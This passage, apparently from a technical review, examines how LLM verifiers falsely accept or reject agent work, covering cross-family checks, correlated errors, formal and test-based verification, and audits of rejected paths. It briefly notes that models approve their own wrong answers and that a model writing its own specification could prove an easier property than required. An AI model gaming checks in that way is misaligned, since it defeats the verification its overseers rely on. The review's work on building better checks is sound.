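
Cross-family checks reportedly help largely by reducing false acceptances. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. When checking answers from other families, more accurate models were slightly less likely to accept wrong ones. The researchers also compared numerical representations of the models' solutions and found that checkers accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar.

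The evidence on false rejections is more limited. Lu and colleagues plot the rates for self-checks, same-family checks and cross-family checks, but don't give exact values. They report that larger models made fewer false rejections and that, in two families of Qwen models, training for reasoning reduced false rejections in self-checks but increased false acceptances. These models had become more willing to accept their own answers, whether right or wrong. Replacing such a self-check with a cross-family check could therefore catch more errors but also reject more correct work.

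Verifier gain wouldn't reveal this problem, because even a large rise in false rejections may barely lower the gain, as in the earlier example with 80 correct steps. The measure suits an agent that can keep generating answers, but not one that might delete its only viable path.

Lu and colleagues also suggest why self-checks add so little with reasoning models. A model that has already checked its work while solving a problem may gain little from checking it again. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for two older model families.

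The study replaces one checker with another rather than combining them. To predict how much a second check would help, a developer would need to know how often the cross-family model accepts correct answers that the first checker rejected. The developer can't infer this rate from a good average score, as the medical study showed.

Song (2026) examined reviewers' individual objections in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items in Korean, including computer programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and five deliberate errors were inserted into each. Claude and three models from other developers then reviewed the items. The table compares reviewers that saw only the item.

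| Reviewer | Findings that matched a planted error | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% |

In all ten versions of the review, including those that used models from other families, between 65% and 79% of findings matched no planted error. These percentages probably overstate the share of unfounded objections, because some unmatched findings may have been genuine faults that the researcher hadn't planted. They also aren't false rejection rates, because all 30 items contained errors.

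Combining one Claude review with one GPT-5.4 review found 82 of 145 planted errors (57%), compared with 43% for two Claude reviews. The combination keeps every objection that either reviewer raises, so if an agent rejected work on that basis, a second reviewer could add false rejections but not remove any. The mixed pair's higher detection rate may not come from mixing model families, because two GPT-5.4 reviews found almost as many errors (76, or 52%).

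Some unfounded objections came from differences in the models' training. Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 unmatched findings by the other models to the reviewer's own training. Of these, 136 were claims that a feature or tool mentioned by Claude didn't exist. The counts are rough because Song classified the findings by keyword and didn't validate the method. A second verifier from another model family could make the same kind of mistake with a new software library, especially if its training ended earlier.

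Severity labels were of limited help in distinguishing matched findings from unmatched ones. In the other models' reviews, 70% of matched findings and 55% of unmatched ones were labeled "Major" or "Critical". Ignoring findings with lower labels would therefore remove 45% of the unmatched findings, but also 30% of the matched ones.

The study has a single author and serious problems with its records. Song excluded one of three runs of Claude reviewing its own work in the same session, because 92% of the descriptions appeared word for word in the script that created the files. The analysis also leaves out 14 failed sessions, and the remaining Claude reviews have no raw output to check. The program that matched findings to planted errors may have scored Claude unfairly, because in the first run 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in new sessions were in English, while the descriptions of the errors were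 in Korean. Small differences between reviewers in the table therefore mean little.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

Models from different developers often share errors even when they don't see each other's answers. Song cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues (2025) of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time. With four options per question, random choices among the wrong answers would match 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. The analysis covers models answering questions, not checking work, but it gives developers a reason to measure how often two strong verifiers make the same errors before relying on them to correct each other.

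Models can also make the same mistake because they have the same incomplete evidence. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive. One of its search tools returned at most 20 documents and reported "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive held 4,772 matches for the year searched. An assistant that relied on this message could tell the user that only 20 documents existed.

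Jeffries wrote false answers based on four kinds of misleading tool output and gave three verifier models each answer along with the tool output the assistant had seen. For three of the four kinds, the models accepted the false answers all 90 times. When the output stated the limits or uncertainty it had originally left out, they rejected the same answers all 90 times. The fourth kind involved confusing a document's number with a scanned page's number, and clearer wording reduced acceptances only from 18 of 30 to 14 of 30.

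Another test separated the effect of the evidence from the effect of the question. Models from two other vendors judged 46 false answers that assistants had actually written.

| Question to the verifier | Accepted with tool output only | Accepted with the missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence support the answer? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

The verifiers rejected every false answer only when they were given the missing facts and asked to use them. Adding the facts without changing the question helped partly, and changing the question alone had no effect.

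Jeffries measured false acceptances, so the results don't show that better evidence reduces false rejections. But missing evidence could easily cause both kinds of error. Giving the retail verifier described earlier access to the order record would probably help more than adding a second model that read the same few messages. The equivalent change to the consistency check in *Flow-of-Options* would be to include the task description.

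Agreement between two verdicts can be a sign of shared mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured how consistent ten models were between producing something and evaluating it. In one test, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answer it. Some models rewrote the question successfully but did not choose that option.

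The researchers compared this self-consistency with how the models performed on medical cases where physicians had confirmed earlier model errors. The more self-consistent models tended to reproduce more of those errors, even after the researchers accounted for their scores on ordinary benchmarks. This association across ten models doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes.

A model with low self-consistency may apply one standard when it writes a plan and another when it checks the plan. It may then reject the plan for breaking a rule it did not apply when writing it. A more consistent model should make fewer false rejections of this kind, but it may also be more likely to approve its own errors. If a developer chooses a second evaluator because it usually agrees with the planner, that evaluator could also approve the planner's errors.

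## Exact checks, trial runs and audits of rejected paths

A second checker only adds another judgment, and a similar model may make the same mistakes as the first. A designer can get firmer evidence by using a program to prove that a path fails, or by running the path. If neither is practical for every rejection, the designer can run a sample of the rejected paths to estimate how often the checker's rejections are wrong.

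### Pruning with a program verifier

In the planning puzzles, exact checkers evaluated complete plans. *VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, 2024) used one inside a tree search to check partly written programs. The programs were in Dafny and Coq, languages in which a verifier checks a proof that the code does what its specification requires.

The language model adds to a partial program, one line or command at a time, until the verifier can pass or fail the addition. If the addition fails, the search discards it and lowers the score of the partial program. If it passes, the search continues from the extended program, or ends if that program is complete.

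Discarding a failed extension is safe because nothing the model writes afterwards can make the program pass. A pass shows only that the code so far contains no error. The code may still not lead to a solution, so the search treats the pass as an upper limit on the program's value.

The algorithm can still make false rejections in one case. If an extension reaches a length limit before the verifier can judge it, the algorithm discards it, even though it could be the start of a long but correct function.

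The researchers tested the method on 15 problems with a 34-billion-parameter model from 2023. With 5,000 tokens per attempt, its success rate was over 30 percentage points higher than that of repeatedly writing whole programs. A tree search that used the verifier only on finished programs came second. All methods failed on four problems. A current model would presumably solve more, but the guarantee behind each rejection depends on the verifier, not the model.

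The verifier checks a program only against the stated property. Here the model also wrote that statement, so it could prove something easier than the task required. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore added a hidden statement that passes only if the model has proved the right property. They also set a minimum number of lines for each problem, which could exclude a correct but unusually short program.

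Many of an agent's choices have no formal statement for a verifier to check. A verifier could confirm that a program from *Flow-of-Options* meets certain formal conditions, but not that a random forest is the best way to predict blueberry yields.

### Translating claims into formal statements

In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025), Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues applied formal checking to explanations in ordinary language. In one test, an agent explained why a program had used a variable before giving it a value. Another model call translated the explanation into facts in Datalog, a logic programming language. A checking program then looked for three linked facts: a variable is unset at one point in the code, the unset value flows to a second point, and the code uses it there.

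The logic is exact, but the model's translations often left out facts that the explanations contained. People judged 88 of the agent's 100 explanations valid. The system confirmed only 18 of these after one translation, and 36 after combining the facts from five. With a stronger model, it confirmed 27 after one translation.

When the system can't confirm an explanation, it answers "don't know". An agent that treated this answer as a rejection would have a false rejection rate of 59%, even after five translations.

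In a second test, the agent judged whether two pieces of code were equivalent. It was wrong about 8 of 20 pairs, and the system caught 6 of these errors. But the system also rejected 3 of the 12 correct answers. In one case, the second piece of code replaced a switch statement with a chain of if statements, and the list of permitted facts was too coarse to show that the two were equivalent.

The system's caution catches some errors but can also cause false rejections. For example, it assumes that functions with different names behave differently. This assumption exposed the agent's false belief that `has_value` and `IsEmpty` were exact opposites, but it would also make the system reject two functions that differ only in name.

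Sistla and colleagues don't check whether the facts match the code. If the agent misreads a line and the translation repeats the mistake, the logic can be valid but the conclusion wrong. In a related problem, the system missed two errors because the agent hadn't retrieved all the relevant code.

### Giving the checker decisive facts

The best evidence that missing facts cause false rejections comes from code review. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, had six models review patches (proposed code changes) by a coding agent built on GPT-5.4. The models first received organised notes, which had not been independently checked, on the changes, the requirements and possible omissions. They then received the results of the official tests. The table covers 32 correct patches and 90 defective ones.

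| Reviewer | Correct patches rejected, unchecked notes | Correct patches rejected, test results | Defects caught, unchecked notes | Defects caught, test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 0% | 70% | 98% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 66% | 9% | 69% | 96% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 44% | 47% | 43% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41% | 0% | 51% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19% | 0% | 28% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 0% | 69% | 100% |

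The reviewers only had to read the official test results, which had already established which patches were correct, so Guo and colleagues present these figures as an upper bound. Even so, Llama-3.1-8B sometimes misread the results. In a separate set of correct patches, it rejected some on the grounds that the tests had failed, although the evidence it was given showed that they had passed. When a test gives a clear result, an ordinary program should read it rather than a language model.

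An agent working on a new task has no official tests, so the researchers had a model write a test for each task and kept it only if the unpatched code failed it. Rejecting patches that failed these tests was right 82% of the time, but accepting patches that passed was right only 30% of the time.

These tests and some simpler checks settled only 36 of 121 cases, and Llama-3.1-8B judged the rest. The whole system rejected 21 of the 32 correct patches (66%), and Llama made 19 of those rejections. Conclusive evidence can nearly eliminate false rejections, but an agent often can't produce it.

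Irrelevant facts can increase false rejections. During development, an execution error unrelated to the patch led the reviewer to reject four of five correct patches.

A checker can also gather facts itself. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), models judged whether a patch was equivalent to a known solution. Those that made a single call without exploring the code were right 80–87% of the time. Judging by the errors, many cases apparently required looking beyond the patch. Exploration didn't help when the source code of an outside library was unavailable, because the checker then guessed a function's behavior from its name.

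### Requiring a fault that a second step confirms

Asking a checker to explain its rejections can make it reject more correct work. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26% of correct programs from HumanEval, a set of programming problems, when it had to answer only yes or no. When the prompt also asked it to explain and fix any fault, the rate rose to 73%. The rates of the other four models rose by 8.5 to 27 percentage points.

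The longer prompt asked for the verdict first, so the written explanation couldn't have informed it. The request for a fix may have led the models to expect a fault. Across the study, nearly half of the explanations for false rejections were broad claims that the logic was wrong, often without an example of an input that would fail.

The results are better when a separate validator tests each objection. Nie and colleagues compared their method, which rejects a solution only for a confirmed substantial error, with a vote among 16 judgments of the whole solution. They set both to reject no more than 5% of valid solutions. With GPT-OSS-120B, their method caught 70% of invalid proofs from the Putnam mathematics competition, while voting caught 38%. On research-level proofs, the rates were 58% and 36%. Training the validator on labelled objections raised their method's rates to 90% and 62%.

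These figures measure how many invalid proofs each method catches at the same limit on false rejections. A designer could instead use the advantage to reject fewer valid proofs, by choosing a more lenient cut-off. But the researchers chose the cut-offs using the same proofs they report results on, so the false rejection rate could exceed 5% on new problems.

With no false rejections allowed, the untrained version caught no invalid Putnam proofs, because the validator upheld an objection to at least one valid proof as consistently as any objection to an invalid one.

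Requiring a correct reason for each rejection would also have let through 56 of the 75 wrong GPQA solutions that GPT-4o-mini rejected in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

For code, the second step can be to run the program. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* proposes testing both the original program and the checker's suggested fix. If the original passes the same tests as the fix, the tests don't support the checker's objection.

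### When to run a rejected path anyway

For many paths, the simplest test is to run them. Let C be the cost of a run, q the chance that a rejected path is good, and V the value of a good path. The agent should skip the run only if

C > q × V

Here q is the share of rejections that are mistakes, not the false rejection rate.

Developing a task in *Flow-of-Options* costs about 62 cents for 15 runs, or roughly 4 cents each. If 20% of rejected paths are good, running one pays off when a good path is worth more than about 21 cents. A $2,000 training run would pay off only if a good path were worth more than $10,000. If a good path is worth $50, the expected gain before costs is $10, so the agent should make the 4-cent run and skip the $2,000 one.

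V is the improvement over what the agent would otherwise have. Once the agent has a working program, another that performs equally well adds almost nothing, so q should be the chance of finding a better one. C includes any harm the run could do, which rules out issuing a customer refund just to test whether it was correct. If the number of runs is fixed, C also includes the value lost by not running an accepted path instead.

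Expert review is an expensive kind of run, and here a good checker saves a lot of work. Nie and colleagues give a formula for the number of solutions an expert must read for each valid one that passes the checker. If p is the share of solutions that are valid, c the share of invalid ones the checker catches and r its false rejection rate, the number is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − c) / (p(1 − r))

If 5% of solutions are valid, the expert reads 20 for each valid one without a checker. Based on the Putnam figures, the expert would read about 13 with voting and 7 with confirmed faults. Only about one in 270 of the solutions rejected using confirmed faults would be valid, so reading them makes sense only if a valid solution is worth more than 270 readings.

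### Lowering priority instead of deleting

An agent can postpone a decision about a rejected path by moving the path down the queue. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use a similar approach in their search, where each partial program has an extra "widen" node. Choosing this node makes the model write another continuation. The node starts with a tenth of the usual exploration weight, so the search tends to go deeper first but can return to try an alternative.

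*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes tools for research in economic theory, treats each objection from a checking model as a lead for a person to investigate. Some objections turned out to be about mismatched conventions or unnecessary generality. The author didn't measure how often people sorted the objections wrongly.

The agent can reserve a fixed share of its runs for rejected paths, so that it tries some of them before its budget runs out. Suppose the checker in the 16-walk example always rejects the same four walks. The table shows the chance that the agent runs the best walk in 15 runs.

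| How the agent uses its 15 runs | Best walk is among the 12 accepted | Best walk is among the 4 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Draws all 15 from accepted walks, with repeats | 73% | 0% |
| Draws 12 from accepted walks, with repeats, and runs 3 different rejected walks | 65% | 75% |
| Runs each accepted walk once, then 3 rejected walks | 100% | 75% |

Compared with the first method, reserving three runs loses 8 points if the checker accepted the best walk and gains 75 if the checker rejected it. The reserve is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the best walk was rejected exceeds about 10%. The third method is at least as good in both cases because it uses no runs on repeats. In a larger search, the accepted paths would use up the whole budget, so the agent would still need a reserve.

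### Auditing a sample of rejections

An audit estimates q by running rejected paths chosen at random. For each rejection, the agent has to log the path, the evidence given to the checker and the checker's stated reason. The log must also distinguish rejected paths from those the agent never sampled, which the network diagrams in *Flow-of-Options* don't do. Before running the rejected paths, the designer decides what counts as a good path, for instance one that scores higher than the best accepted path.

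Suppose a checker rejects 60 paths and the designer runs them all. Twelve turn out to be good, and 180 of the accepted paths are good.

- The share of rejections that were wrong is 12/60, or 20%.
- The false rejection rate is 12/(12 + 180) = 12/192, or about 6%.

The 20% is exact for these 60 paths. As an estimate of how the checker will do on similar work, it has a 95% interval of 12% to 32% by Wilson's formula for proportions. The interval for the false rejection rate is about 4% to 11%.

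Whether 60 runs are enough depends on the decision. If a run costs 4 cents, running a rejected path is worthwhile once a good path is worth more than a threshold between about 13 and 35 cents, so the agent should run it in almost any realistic case. If a run costs $2,000, the threshold is between about $6,300 and $17,000, and a designer whose good paths are worth $10,000 still wouldn't know whether to run a rejected one.

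If there are too many rejections to run them all, evaluators can run a sample, but they must scale the result up to all rejections before calculating the false rejection rate. For example, if 12 of 60 sampled rejections turn out to be good, then about 200 of 1,000 total rejections are false. If the module also accepted 3,000 good paths, there are an estimated 3,200 good paths in total, and the false rejection rate is 200/3,200, or about 6%. Without scaling up, the calculation would be 12/3,012, which gives a misleading 0.4%.

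If an audit of 60 runs finds no false rejections, up to about 5% of rejections could still be wrong. The uncertainty is greater if many rejections come from the same task or repeat the same objection, as in the medical study, so the sample should cover many tasks.

The runs need a reliable test. Yin and colleagues dropped 35 tasks from their benchmark because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. An audit with that program could count bad paths as good and overstate the checker's false rejections. A single failed run can also make a good early step in a long task look bad, because the agent may have made an unrelated error later.

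### Testing the checker on known-good work

A designer can test a checker before using it by giving it work already known to be correct. A checker that rejects everything fails on the first item. The test would also expose the reward model that Gupta and Joshi describe, which has a false rejection rate of 39% and therefore a less than 1% chance of accepting ten correct answers in a row.

Detecting a lower false rejection rate takes more test items. A checker that falsely rejects 6% of correct items still has a better than one-in-four chance of accepting 20 in a row. The test should also include wrong items, because otherwise a checker that accepts everything would get a perfect score.

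The correct items also have to vary in ways the task permits. Yin and colleagues describe a program, written by GPT-5.6-sol, that checked a booking cancellation. The program required the agent's raw output in a particular data format, but the model's own test supplied output that had already been converted, so it did not check that requirement. The program rejected all seven valid solutions. A program that the same model wrote in a different harness accepted all seven, and both programs rejected all 20 invalid solutions.

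Yin and colleagues recommend tracing every condition in a checker to a requirement of the task, then testing the checker with a solution that differs in some permitted way. They also suggest reserving part of the run budget for testing the finished checker. They haven't measured the effect of either step, but one of their retail tasks shows how a successful run can help. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two checking programs for the task, each in a different harness. For one, it carried out the requested exchange and recorded the resulting database state, and that program accepted all nine valid solutions. The other program relied on repeating an exchange that the model had never run successfully, and it accepted none of the nine.
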